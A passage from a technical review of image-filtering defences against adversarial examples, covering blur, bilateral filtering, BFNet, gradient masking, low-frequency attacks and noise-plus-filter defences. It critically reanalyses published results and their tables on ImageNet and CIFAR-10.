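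Smoothing did less well in a recent re-test. Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026), in *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, attacked 500 images with FGSM and tried six kinds of preprocessing without retraining. At their smallest attack budget, a Gaussian blur with σ = 2 restored the correct label for 29% of the images on which the attack had fooled ResNet-50. For two small networks, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, the figures were 18% and 0.4%. A median filter with a 5×5 window did worse on all three networks. The best result on ResNet-50 was 52%, from rounding colours to 16 levels per channel, which involves no spatial smoothing.

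Smoothing also made the classifier much less accurate on clean images. On photographs that EfficientNetB0 had labelled correctly, accuracy fell to 74% after a blur with σ = 1 and to 63% with σ = 2.

These numbers need some caution. Mukta and colleagues acknowledge that EfficientNetB0's input scaling distorted their measurements of image quality, and the model's near-total failure to recover may have a similar cause. Their smallest budget is only about an eighth of one 8-bit grey level, a surprisingly small change to fool ResNet-50 on 94% of images.

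Mukta and colleagues blame the poor results on depthwise-separable convolutions, which filter each channel separately before mixing them, and write that nobody had tested preprocessing on networks of this type. However, Xu and colleagues had tested it nine years earlier on MobileNet, which is such a network. The 2×2 median filter recovered 22% of the FGSM images and more than 80% of the Carlini–Wagner images. The choice of attack therefore seems to matter at least as much as the architecture, and a study that uses only FGSM cannot separate their effects.

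Other recent work also finds that simple smoothing has limits. *ForensicsSAM* (2025) compared four operations on attacked networks that detect forged images. Gaussian blur helped, while JPEG compression, added noise and resizing restored detection only marginally. Applying such operations to every image made detection worse on clean ones. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026), which argues for its own filter, describes some earlier filters as sensitive to their settings and weaker against strong attacks.

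### Retraining on filtered images

Filtered images can confuse a network trained on sharp ones, so Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet with and without retraining. They used FGSM, iterated FGSM, DeepFool and a Carlini–Wagner attack, and defined the attack budget as the ℓ2 norm of the change divided by that of the image. Most of their tables use a budget of 0.06, which is roughly 6/255 per pixel value, judging by their example for iterated FGSM.

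They tried five transformations:

- cropping the image at random and enlarging the crops
- rounding colours to 3 bits per channel
- JPEG compression
- total variation minimisation, which drops half the pixels at random and rebuilds the image with as little difference between neighbouring pixels as it can
- image quilting, which rebuilds the image from 5×5 patches of clean photographs.

Total variation minimisation is the closest of these to edge-preserving smoothing.

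ResNet-50, without retraining, correctly labelled 30–40% of attacked images after total variation minimisation or quilting, compared with a clean accuracy of 76%. Averaging over random crops gave 40–60%, but the network had already seen cropped images in training. Retraining on transformed images raised accuracy greatly, and with quilting it came close to clean accuracy.

However, retraining had also changed the network. The attacker had computed the perturbations against the old ResNet-50, and so was wrong about the weights as well as unaware of the transformation. Guo and colleagues then ran the attacks again on the retrained networks, still without the transformation. For quilting, the results were:

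| Attack | Computed against the old network | Computed against the retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 69.7% |
| FGSM | 65.5% | 39.6% |
| Iterated FGSM | 65.6% | 33.2% |
| DeepFool | 65.2% | 34.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 | 64.1% | 30.5% |

When the attacker had the retrained network's weights, accuracy with quilting was 26 to 34 percentage points lower, even though the attack still ignored quilting. Much of the apparent robustness after retraining therefore came from testing with attacks designed for an outdated network. In the harder test, total variation minimisation scored 31 to 48%, compared with 66.3% on clean images, while colour rounding and JPEG compression were weak.

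Guo and colleagues thought plain smoothing, such as median filtering, was probably a weak defence because an informed attacker can compute gradients through it. They relied instead on randomness and operations without usable gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reproduced their accuracy figures on another network and then reported circumventing their defence.

*Low-Pass Image Filtering to Achieve Adversarial Robustness* (Ziyadinov and Tereshonok, 2023) is the most direct test of Gaussian blur with retraining. Ziyadinov and Tereshonok argue that blurring turns the problem of adversarial attacks into the easier one of recognising blurred pictures, which training can solve. To support this, they blurred an image and an FGSM perturbation separately and measured how similar each stayed to its original. The perturbation lost similarity faster, and almost none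 remained beyond a σ of 10 pixels.

In one study, researchers left half of the training images sharp and blurred the other half by random amounts, up to a filter size of a tenth of the image. At test time they computed the FGSM perturbation, added it to the image, blurred the result and classified it. They used a small network of about 915,000 parameters and EfficientNetB3, a larger relative of EfficientNetB0, on four datasets: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, Natural Images (6,899 photographs in eight categories) and 2,188 pictures of hands playing rock-paper-scissors. For each pairing of network and dataset, they tried 441 combinations of attack strength and filter size.

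The table gives accuracy on attacked images before and after filtering. The column headings give the change to each pixel as a share of the brightness range, so 5% is about 13/255 and 20% is 51/255. The paper's table of results does not include CIFAR-10.

| Network and dataset | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, Natural Images | 20.6% → 91.3% | 20.6% → 90.0% | – | 18.8% → 89.4% |
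| Small network, rock-paper-scissors | 73.8% → 94.7% | 66.0% → 87.9% | – | 57.6% → 73.8% |
| EfficientNetB3, Natural Images | 97.7% → 100% | 81.4% → 99.6% | – | 25.0% → 88.1% |
| EfficientNetB3, ImageNet | – | – | 69.9% → 78.1% | 48.1% → 72.0% |

Ziyadinov and Tereshonok summarise this as an average gain of 8.8, where the gain is the error rate without the filter divided by the error rate with it. Much of that average comes from one result, EfficientNetB3 on Natural Images, where the error rate fell from 18.6% to 0.4%, a gain of 46.5. Without that result, the average is about 4.7. On ImageNet, by far the hardest of the datasets, the gain is only 1.4 to 1.9.

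Retraining did not help in every case. On the rock-paper-scissors pictures, the network trained with blurred images performed well against changes below 3% of the brightness range, but above that, the network trained only on sharp images gained more from filtering. Training with blur did widen the range of filter sizes that improved accuracy, so the choice of size mattered less.

The attack is crude and, even with large budgets, too weak to test any defence well. An undefended EfficientNetB3 still labelled 69.9% of ImageNet correctly when every pixel moved by 15% of the brightness range, almost five times the usual budget. The authors also picked the filter size that gave the highest total accuracy on the same attacked test images, which favours the defence. They report only a slight loss of clean accuracy, but their table has no results for clean images.

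The filter sizes are also hard to interpret. Ziyadinov and Tereshonok give them as percentages of image size and find that 7% to 10% works best. If these are values of σ, a 7% blur halves the amplitude of patterns as coarse as 2.7 cycles per image, and it is hard to see how a network could then recognise 78% of ImageNet. The percentages may instead refer to the filter's whole window.

Ziyadinov and Tereshonok presume that the method would also work against PGD, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, but they left testing this for future research. The MobileNet results give some support to this presumption for DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, but less for attacks that take many steps and use their whole budget, such as BIM. Ziyadinov and Tereshonok expect the method to do badly against low-frequency attacks. They also suggest that filtering brings a network's logic closer to that of people, who recognise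 the shapes of objects as a whole, but they measured only accuracy, not shape bias.

### Stickers on road signs and BlurNet

All of these defences assume that the perturbation is faint. In *BlurNet*, Raju and Lipasti (2019) studied an attack that computes black and white stickers for a stop sign so that a classifier mistakes it for another sign. A sticker is plainly visible and covers many neighbouring pixels, so a blur softens its border but leaves most of its area unchanged. They saw no significant difference between the Fourier spectra of a clean stop sign and a stickered one, and concluded that filtering the input was a questionable defence. They compared only one pair of images, by eye, but the result fits what a blur does to large patches.

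They did find sharp spikes in the network's first-layer feature maps, the grids of numbers that the first layer produces from the image. So they put the blur after the first layer, and compared it with a blur on the input. They computed the stickers against the unfiltered network and tested 40 images of stop signs:

| Position and size of the blur | Clean signs labelled correctly | Successful attacks |
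|---|---|---|
| No blur | 40 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Input, 3×3 | 40 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| Input, 5×5 | 40 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| First-layer maps, 3×3 | 40 of 40 | 26 of 40 |
| First-layer maps, 5×5 | 35 of 40 | 7 of 40 |

Blurring the feature maps clearly worked better here, but the two blurs may not have been equally wide. Blurring before or after a convolution gives the same result, so the advantage has to come from something else in the layer. It could come from the nonlinear step after the convolution, or from skipped pixels. Many first layers skip pixels, and a 5×5 blur on their output then covers a wider part of the image than a 5×5 blur on the input. A wider input blur might have closed some of the gap.

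Raju and Lipasti next trained networks to keep their first-layer maps smooth and gave the attacker the weights. The most robust version penalised total variation in the maps. With the attacker's most effective wrong label, stickers succeeded on 17.5% of images, and on 20% when the attack also accounted for the penalty. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 91% to 85.6%. Stickers succeeded much more often against a trained 5×5 blur, on 47.5% of images, and on 75% when the attacker restricted them to low frequencies.

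Raju and Lipasti also ran PGD, an attack that can change any pixel in the image, for ten steps with a max-norm budget of 8/255. It succeeded on every image against every version of BlurNet, as it did against the undefended network. They explain that their filters rely on the perturbation staying in one part of the sign.

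## Tests against attackers who know the filter

Ratzlaff and Li tested bilateral filtering against attackers who knew about the filter and attackers who did not, so their results show roughly how much of the protection depends on the attacker's ignorance.

### From hand-tuned filters to BFNet

Ratzlaff and Li began with attackers who knew the classifier but not the filter. They attacked three ImageNet classifiers with five methods, then tuned the filter by hand to recover the label the classifier had given the original photograph. This worked for 94.2% to 99.2% of the adversarial images, depending on the classifier and the attack. These figures are closer to an upper limit than to the performance of a practical defence, because tuning the filter this way requires the original label, and a system in use has neither that label nor information about whether the image was attacked.

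They then trained a small network to choose the window size, σs and σr for each image. It receives the image together with a map of how sharply brightness changes from pixel to pixel, which adversarial perturbations tend to increase. It learned from adversarial images for which the team had already found up to ten settings that worked. With the chosen settings, Inception V3 did well on new adversarial images:

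| Attack, computed without the filter | Accuracy without the filter | Accuracy with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8% | 71.7% |
| FGSM (one step) | 30.1% | 71.0% |
| PGD (40 steps) | 0.2% | 71.6% |
| MI-FGSM (many steps with momentum) | 0.1% | 63.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.1% | 71.1% |
| DeepFool | 0.7% | 70.1% |
| L-BFGS (small ℓ2 change) | 0.0% | 64.2% |

The filter undid almost all of the damage from four of the six attacks. Most of the remaining loss came from the filter itself, which lowers accuracy on clean images by 7 percentage points. This is much better than in the feature-squeezing tests by Xu and colleagues, where smoothing recovered at most 41% of the images attacked with FGSM or BIM, even when the perturbations were very small. Part of the difference may arise because the network that chose the filter settings was trained on images from most of the same attacks.

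Ratzlaff and Li then let the attacker compute gradients through BFNet, their network with the bilateral filter as its first layer. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs this way, using the classifiers' ordinary weights. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded. Budgets are on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, with 8-bit equivalents in brackets.

| Budget | Inception V3, no filter, one step | Inception V3, filter, one step | Inception V3, filter, ten steps | Inception-ResNet V2, filter, one step | Inception-ResNet V2, filter, ten steps |
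|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (13/255) | 73.2% | 30.2% | 21.0% | 42.6% | 59.0% |
| 0.15 (19/255) | 78.6% | 36.6% | 30.1% | 55.4% | 38.6% |
| 0.3 (38/255) | 93.2% | 46.6% | 42.2% | 75.4% | 59.4% |
| 0.5 (64/255) | 99.0% | 63.2% | 52.4% | 91.0% | 74.6% |
| 0.75 (96/255) | 100.0% | 90.8% | 53.4% | 99.6% | 80.2% |
| 1.0 (128/255) | 100.0% | 99.8% | 70.8% | 99.6% | 91.8% |

The one-step attack is FGSM and the ten-step attack is MI-FGSM. At a budget of 0.3, the filter halved FGSM's success on Inception V3, from 93.2% to 46.6%, when the attacker knew about the filter. It had stopped the same attack almost completely when the attacker was unaware of it, so knowing about the filter restored much of the attack's success, even with a single step.

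The two tests are only roughly comparable. Their settings probably differed, because 30.1% accuracy under an FGSM attack made without knowledge of the filter is inconsistent with a 93.2% success rate at the same stated budget. The paper's unfiltered results also contain two identical columns, one for MI-FGSM on Inception V3 and one for FGSM on Inception-ResNet V2. This looks like a copying error, so neither column is a reliable baseline.

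### Robustness or gradient masking

BFNet did far better against DeepFool, which doesn't limit the size of its perturbations. The average ℓ2 size of those perturbations rose from 0.43 to 148.29 on Inception V3, and from 0.44 to 187.45 on Inception-ResNet V2. On Inception V3, the typical change to each of the 268,203 values in a 299 × 299 colour image rose from about a tenth of an 8-bit level to about 36 levels. Ratzlaff and Li conclude that an attacker has to leave clearly visible patterns to defeat the filter.

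The other possibility is gradient masking, where much smaller perturbations exist but the attack fails to find them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner describe three ways in which a defence can ruin the gradient that an attack follows:

- It contains a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding, or one that makes the computed gradient wrong.
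- It changes the image or the network at random, so a gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next.
- It chains so many computations together that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 conference whose designers claimed robustness against attackers with full knowledge of the system. Seven of them relied on gradients being useless to the attacker. Depending on the defence, the team used approximate gradients, averaged gradients over the defence's random choices, or reformulated the search for adversarial images. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

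The input transformations of Guo and colleagues, including total variation minimisation and image quilting, were among the six defences. In the original tests, the best versions kept more than 60% accuracy at the smallest budget. At that budget, Athalye and colleagues reduced the strongest one's accuracy to 0% and made the classifier give a wrong label of their choice every time. They found no masking in adversarial training, which still had 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031.

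Ratzlaff and Li describe their bilateral filter as a projection that moves an image back to the nearest natural-looking one. Defense-GAN, one of the seven defences, also projects images, but onto the set of pictures that an image generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial images inside that set, which even a perfect projection would leave unchanged. Their attack on the actual system, whose projection is imperfect, succeeded only 45% of the time. A bilateral filter could in principle also leave adversarial images unchanged, if some are already smooth between edges.

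Athalye and colleagues note that attackers can often defeat a smooth filter by computing gradients through it. They also list signs that an attack is failing for reasons other than the defence's robustness, and three of these signs appear in BFNet's results.

Against BFNet, ten-step attacks did worse than one-step attacks in 11 of the 12 comparisons. They should do at least as well, because they can adjust after each step. The ten-step attack on Inception-ResNet V2 succeeded 59.0% of the time at a budget of 0.1 but only 38.6% at 0.15. A larger budget should not lower the success rate, since it permits every change that a smaller one does.

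The third sign is that attacks could fail even with a very large budget. At a budget of 1.0, an attacker can turn every pixel the same mid-grey. The classifier gives a blank grey square one fixed label, so this attack would succeed on almost every photograph. The ten-step attack on Inception V3 had a success rate of only 70.8%.

DeepFool seems to have had a similar problem. An FGSM perturbation with a budget of 0.1 has an ℓ2 size of about 52 on these images. Without the filter, DeepFool needed changes about 120 times smaller than that, as one would expect from an attack designed to find small changes. With the filter, it needed changes of size 148 on average, about as large as the perturbations of size 155 with which FGSM, a single-step attack, fooled nearly half of the images.

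The 345-fold rise is therefore probably mostly gradient masking. It would also be hard to explain as real robustness, because a bilateral filter barely weakens slow changes in brightness. All of Ratzlaff and Li's attacks follow gradients, so misleading gradients in BFNet would weaken them all. A gradient-free attack would have been a useful check.

A more recent test suggests that the real gain is small. Stalder and colleagues used the bilateral filter alone on CIFAR-10, in both training and inference. Accuracy under a max-norm attack of about 8/255 rose from 0.2% to 1.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 74.5% to 69.0%.

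### BFNet with adversarial training

Ratzlaff and Li also trained BFNet on adversarial examples, and compared it with the best-known adversarially trained network of the time, by Madry and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and the same network design, the results were:

| | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFNet, trained against PGD | 87.1% | 55.2% | 50.4% |
| Madry and colleagues' network | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.6% |

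The filter appears to add 4.8 percentage points of robust accuracy under 20-step PGD with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but it adds nothing under FGSM. Twenty steps of PGD is a weak test today. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, enough for each attack to stop improving. BFNet had also trained against PGD. AutoAttack is less likely to fail because of a misleading gradient, since it combines several attacks, including one that needs no gradients.

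BFNet's results on handwritten digits give another reason for doubt. After training against PGD, it kept 98.0% accuracy under PGD but only 95.5% under FGSM, so the single-step attack was again more effective than the multi-step one. PGD was the stronger attack on Madry and colleagues' network, as expected, with accuracy of 93.2% under PGD and 95.6% under FGSM.

Masked gradients can also spoil adversarial training. If the filter produces misleading gradients for the attack that generates the training examples, the network learns from examples that are too easy. Athalye and colleagues found this with thermometer encoding, a defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. Combined with adversarial training, it had 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against its designers' attack, but 30% against a stronger one. Adversarial training alone had about 50%, so adding the encoding made the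 network less robust.

BFNet's results show that a model can resist a weak attack and still fail against a stronger one. A smaller version trained against FGSM scored 70.6% under FGSM but 12.2% under PGD.

Standards have become stricter since then, partly because defences kept failing even after their designers had tested them with attacks that took the defence into account. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences, all of whose designers had attempted such tests. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that this kind of evaluation can't be automated because attacks must be carefully adjusted to each defence. So although a good score under AutoAttack is much stronger evidence than one under 20-step PGD, a defence with an unusual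 filter still needs to be tested with attacks designed for that filter.

### Low-pass filters, wavelets and JPEG

Shaham and colleagues compared a low-pass filter with several other ways of simplifying an image. One kept only a coarse version built from wavelets, which are short wave patterns that each cover a small part of the image. Another used principal component analysis (PCA) to keep the patterns that account for most of the variation between images. They also tested JPEG compression, which splits the image into small blocks, describes each block as a sum of waves, and rounds the strengths of the waves, usually more roughly for fine detail. Soft-thresholding, which they tested too, reduces the strength of every pattern by a fixed amount and removes any pattern weaker than that amount.

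One study used three common types of attack to test low-pass filtering and other simple defences that need no retraining. In the black-box setting, the attacker has little or no access to the classifier. In the grey-box setting, the attacker knows the classifier but not the defence, and in the white-box setting, the attacker knows both. JPEG compression did better than the other defences in most of the settings. Soft-thresholding did well in particular cases and reduced accuracy on clean images less. The plain low-pass filter was therefore usually not the best choice.

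JPEG and soft-thresholding have an advantage on clean images over a low-pass filter, which removes high-frequency waves regardless of their strength. Both can keep strong ones, such as those that belong to a sharp edge, as can the bilateral filter.

JPEG's lead against fully informed attackers is harder to interpret. Unlike a low-pass filter, JPEG has a rounding step with no useful gradient, so part of its lead may be due to gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues defeated JPEG compression with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).

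### Harmful perturbations at low frequencies

An attacker who knows the filter can get past strong low-pass filtering only if harmful perturbations exist at low frequencies, and experiments on ordinary networks suggest that many do.

In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo and colleagues ran a Carlini–Wagner attack on ImageNet photographs and allowed it to use only the slowest waves. They used the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that splits an image into cosine waves. The last column below converts their mean squared errors into the typical change to a pixel value:

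| Share of the frequency range, in each direction | Numbers the attack could choose | Success rate | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 100% | 1.3/255 |
| Lowest 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 2.1/255 |
| Lowest 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 3.2/255 |
| Lowest 1/32 | 147 | 56.0% | 3.2/255 |

The attack still fooled the network on every image when it could use only 1/64 of the numbers, and it needed changes only about 60% larger. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, the lowest eighth of the range reaches up to 14 cycles per image, the frequency of the tabby's stripes in the earlier example. A Gaussian blur with σ = 1 would keep at least 86% of the amplitude of every wave that the attack used, and a blur strong enough to stop this perturbation would also remove the stripes.

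Guo and colleagues then tested attackers who could not compute gradients and saw only whether the network still gave the original label. The network now had an input defence, either JPEG compression or rounding to 3 bits per colour. The boundary attack, which starts from a wrongly labelled image and gradually moves it closer to the original, made no progress with ordinary random noise. With low-frequency noise, it reduced the typical change to about 8/255 after 30,000 queries. The attacker did not know which defence was in use.

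Low-frequency noise also helps attackers when there is no defence. *Guessing Smart* reports that it raised the success rate within 15,000 queries from 33% to 57% for a similar attack that aimed for one particular wrong label.

Sharma and colleagues tested the preprocessing steps from the four best defences in a 2017 competition: a trained denoiser, random resizing and padding, a set of geometric transformations, and median smoothing. They put each one in front of the same adversarially trained ImageNet network, but computed the attacks against the network alone.

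The attackers were unaware of the defence, but the preprocessing steps still added almost no robustness against low-frequency perturbations. The attack succeeded as often against the competition-winning denoiser as it did with no denoiser. A filter can therefore fail even against an attacker who doesn't know about it, if the perturbation happens to be smooth. The good results in many earlier tests depended on the attacks being mostly high-frequency, as well as on the attackers not knowing about the filter.

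The researchers also restricted the attack to the same number of high, middle or randomly chosen frequencies, to test whether low frequencies mattered or whether any smaller search space would have helped. All three versions did worse than the low-frequency attack.

In Sharma and colleagues' tests, low frequencies gave the attacker no advantage against undefended networks, and the perturbations were visible, although the objects remained recognisable. They suggest that a defender who cares only about invisible changes might therefore make some progress by relying on low frequencies, even without adversarial training. Guo and colleagues' perturbations were much smaller and hard to see, but that test was against an undefended network.

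On CIFAR-10, restricting the frequencies only weakened the attack. Against an adversarially trained network, the attack's success rate at 8/255 was 54.6% with all frequencies, 46.4% with the lowest quarter of the waves and 26.5% with the lowest 16 of 1,024. A filter that limited attackers to the lowest quarter might therefore lower the success rate by a few percentage points on such small images, as long as the network didn't become more sensitive to the remaining frequencies.

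Training on filtered images seems to cause that problem. In *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness* (2024), Zhang, Luo and colleagues trained MobileNetV1 from scratch on ImageNet photographs that contained only frequencies below a cutoff. They then ran PGD attacks restricted to those frequencies on this network and on an ordinary one, which was trained on unfiltered photographs and had 73.2% clean accuracy.

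| Frequencies kept, in cycles per image | Retrained network, clean | Retrained network, attacked within this range | Ordinary network, attacked within this range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–65 | 72.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 0–25 | 66.5% | 0.2% | 5.0% |
| 0–15 | 58.6% | 0.3% | 17.5% |
| 0–10 | 52.0% | 0.5% | 31.1% |
| 0–5 | 34.9% | 0.7% | 50.6% |

The retrained networks recognised a surprising number of very blurry photographs but had almost no robustness. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on low frequencies alone makes a network less robust. The last two columns don't establish whether this holds for a real defence, because the ordinary network could still use undisturbed fine detail that the retrained one never received. An attacker who can use every frequency reduces the ordinary network's accuracy to about 0.1%. Filtering out everything above 15 cycles per image raises this robust accuracy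 by about 0.2 percentage points but lowers clean accuracy by nearly 15 points.

Caution is also needed because the attack takes the sign of each pixel's gradient, which spreads some of the perturbation into frequencies outside the chosen range. If the images were not filtered again after the attack, this leakage reached the retrained networks and may have made them look weaker than a system with a filter at its input. They were certainly vulnerable to frequencies absent from training: when the attack used only these, the network trained on 0–15 cycles per image scored 0.0%. This fits the earlier argument that filtering only the training images leaves a network open to high-frequency attacks.

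The result most favourable to low frequencies comes from a design that does not filter the image. Liao, Yeh and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in the Spatial Frequency Domain*, replaced the first layers of several networks with a fixed layer that divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and measures the strength of 64 waves for each colour in each block. High frequencies remain available, but the network can use low ones directly.

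On ten easy ImageNet categories, a ResNet-18 with this layer kept 31.2% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.01 (about 2.6/255). A version with a learned first layer of the same size kept 5.8%. Replacing 3 of the 192 learned filters with fixed block-averaging filters raised accuracy to 26.4%, so most of the gain came from the lowest frequency. Using the highest-frequency quarter of the fixed filters instead gave 10.1%.

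This is better evidence than BFNet's, because the attack computed gradients through the whole network and used more steps, but its pixel budget was only a third of the usual 8/255. When Liao and colleagues perturbed the wave strengths instead of the pixels, networks with the fixed layer fell below 18% accuracy in 21 of 24 tests. In the other three, all on photographs of flowers, accuracy was 21.5% to 49.5%. These attacks left visible patterns and could change a pixel by up to 31/255 even at the smaller of their two limits, so they do not show that the layer would fail at the original pixel budget.

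## Filtering combined with noise and adversarial training

Stalder and colleagues found that the bilateral filter alone raised accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images only from 0.2% to 1.0%. Their proposed defence, presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, adds random Gaussian noise to every pixel and then runs the filter many times. Combined with adversarial training, it comes close to the top of the RobustBench ranking. The filter's contribution to this result is harder to establish.

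### The geometric argument

Stalder and colleagues treat an image as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. A ball of radius r around that point contains every perturbed image within the budget. They define the adversarial volume, V, as the size of the part of the ball where the network gives a wrong label but a person would still give the right one. They keep V fixed and ask which shape of region would be worst for each defence.

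An ideal filter pulls an attacked image back towards the original. Wrong regions near the edge of the ball are then out of reach, because an attacker would have to start outside the ball to land there after filtering. The dangerous shape is a thin filament that starts at the edge and runs inwards, close to the image. If its cross-section is S, its length is V ÷ S and its tip is at a distance of r − V ÷ S from the image. Let λmin be the share of a perturbation that survives in the direction the filter weakens most. To land on the tip after filtering, the attacker needs a perturbation of at most (r − V ÷ S) ÷ λmin, which fits the budget if

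V ≥ r · (1 − λmin) · S

With λmin = 0.25, for example, the filament has to cover three quarters of the distance from the edge to the image.

Noise pushes the attacked image in a random direction, which nearly always moves it off a thin filament but may leave it inside a large, compact region. Noise is therefore least effective against a sphere around the attacked image. An attacker facing both defences would need a filament that gets close to the image and a sphere at the end of it, which takes more volume. Stalder and colleagues therefore expect the combination to stop attacks that would get past either defence alone.

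The argument assumes that the filter leaves clean images unchanged, but no real filter does, and the effect is large. On CIFAR-10, the filter lowered clean accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, even though the network had been trained with it. A filter works only from pixel values, so it treats faint fur and an equally faint perturbation alike. If it halves both the perturbation and the difference between a cat's fur and a dog's, turning one into the other is no harder for an attacker. An ideal filter could also be applied repeatedly without damaging the image. Ten passes that each keep 80% of a perturbation would leave 11% of it, but a real filter would also remove some of the image with each pass.

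The inequality is also weak because it uses λmin, the share that survives in the direction where the filter is strongest, whereas an attacker would choose a direction where it is weak. Ruling out attacks would require replacing λmin with λmax, the share that survives in the weakest direction. For Gaussian and bilateral filters λmax is 1, so the required volume is zero and the argument doesn't rule out any attacks.

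The part about noise doesn't fit the experiments well either. On CIFAR-10, the noise had a variance of 0.032 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, so it typically changed each value by 0.18, or 46/255. Over the 3,072 values of an image, the noise has an ℓ2 length of about 9.9, while a perturbation of 8/255 has a length of at most 1.7. The noisy image is therefore far outside the ball used in the argument to measure adversarial volume. Noise alone left accuracy at 25.5% under a standard attack, although it would be a nearly perfect defence if only errors inside the ball mattered. Stalder and colleagues explicitly assume that the adversarial region is isolated, with few errors beyond it, but this is probably wrong.

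A simpler explanation for the benefit of noise is that a network trained on very noisy pictures has to become less sensitive to small changes in general. The noise was always applied in both training and inference, so the results don't show which of the two matters.

### Results without adversarial training

To test each component, Stalder and colleagues trained a small network, EfficientNet-B0, on CIFAR-10 with the noise, the filter or both. The attacks include APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and PGD with expectation over transformation (EoT), which averages the gradient over several random draws of the noise. The perturbation budget was about 8/255 in the max norm and 0.51 in the ℓ2 norm. They applied the filter ten times unless the table gives another number.

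| Defence | Clean | FGSM | APGD, max norm | PGD with EoT, max norm | APGD, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 3.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Filter | 69.0% | 10.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 11.9% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 22.8% | 25.5% | 12.0% | 49.6% |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 33.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% | 58.5% |
| Filter, then noise | 67.5% | 30.8% | 28.1% | 15.1% | 54.1% |
| Noise, then filter (50 passes at inference) | 67.4% | 43.9% | 47.3% | 30.8% | 65.1% |
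| A fast form of adversarial training | 71.0% | 43.7% | 48.1% | 40.3% | 58.6% |

Noise produces most of the gain, but adding the filter clearly helps. Under APGD with the max norm, the filter alone added 0.8 percentage points, noise alone added 25.3, and the two together added about 36. The combined gain exceeded the sum of the separate gains in four of the five attacks Stalder and colleagues tried. They call this "supralinear" and take it as support for their geometric argument.

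A combined gain larger than the sum of the separate gains is weak evidence that the filter and the noise work in different ways, because accuracy doesn't rise evenly with the strength of a defence. Suppose the filter forces every attack to be 20% larger. Nearly all attacks on an undefended network need much less than the full perturbation budget, so the extra 20% makes almost no difference. With noise in place, many more images need an attack close to the full budget, and the extra 20% pushes many of those attacks over it. The combined gain would then exceed the sum even if the filter and the noise worked in exactly the same way.

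The accuracies in the APGD column also overstate robustness. The attack ran for only ten steps, and the single-step FGSM lowered accuracy more than APGD did for the network with noise alone, both versions with noise and then filtering, and even the adversarially trained network. The EoT attack took 50 steps, with two draws of noise at each, and cut the accuracy of the basic combination from 36.5% to 18.9%. Under that attack, the best version of the preprocessor is about ten percentage points less accurate than even a form of adversarial training that takes little compute, though the preprocessor does better under the ℓ2 attack.

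When the test images contained random noise with a variance of 0.03, the filter alone raised accuracy from 31.9% to 60.3%, but it gave almost no protection against perturbations that an attacker had computed using the filter.

The filter did much better on Imagenet10, a set of ten ImageNet categories with 1,300 photographs each. The budget for this dataset was about 4/255. The last column shows results for TABPDA, an attack that Stalder and colleagues designed against their own defence.

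| Defence | Clean | APGD | PGD with EoT | TABPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 10.9% | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| Filter | 86.7% | 27.0% | 28.1% | 30.7% |
| Noise | 87.4% | 38.2% | 36.1% | 39.6% |
| Noise, then filter | 86.6% | 37.9% | 37.1% | 39.0% |
| Filter, then noise | 85.5% | 39.8% | 39.1% | 40.4% |

The filter alone raised accuracy under APGD by 16 points and lowered clean accuracy by about one point. Adding the filter to noise gave no clear further gain, as the last three rows differ by no more than the usual variation between training runs. Stalder and colleagues suspect that each method already gets most of the robustness available.

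The results on CIFAR-10 and Imagenet10 are hard to compare because the Imagenet10 test used half the budget, three times the noise variance and a different filter. The filter's range width σr was 10 on the first pass, on a scale where black and white differ by 1. A setting that high almost eliminates edge protection, so the first pass is close to a plain average over 5 by 5 pixels. On later passes σr was 0.5, ten times the CIFAR-10 value. The good result on Imagenet10 is therefore partly evidence about ordinary blurring.

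### Results with adversarial training

For their main results, Stalder and colleagues trained wide residual networks (WRNs) with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against stable predictions under attack. They added synthetic images from a generative model to the CIFAR-10 training set. In WRN-28-10, the first number is the depth and the second is the width. "20/80" in the table means 20 filter passes in training and 80 at inference.

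| Network and preprocessor | Synthetic images | Clean | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with EoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4, none | 1 million | 87.44% | 58.28% | – |
| WRN-28-4, 10/50 | 1 million | 86.32% | 67.24% | 62.36% |
| WRN-28-10, none | 1 million | 88.96% | 61.60% | – |
| WRN-28-10, 10/50 | 1 million | 87.70% | 68.56% | 63.68% |
| WRN-28-10, 20/80 | 1 million | 88.24% | 69.60% | 67.2% |
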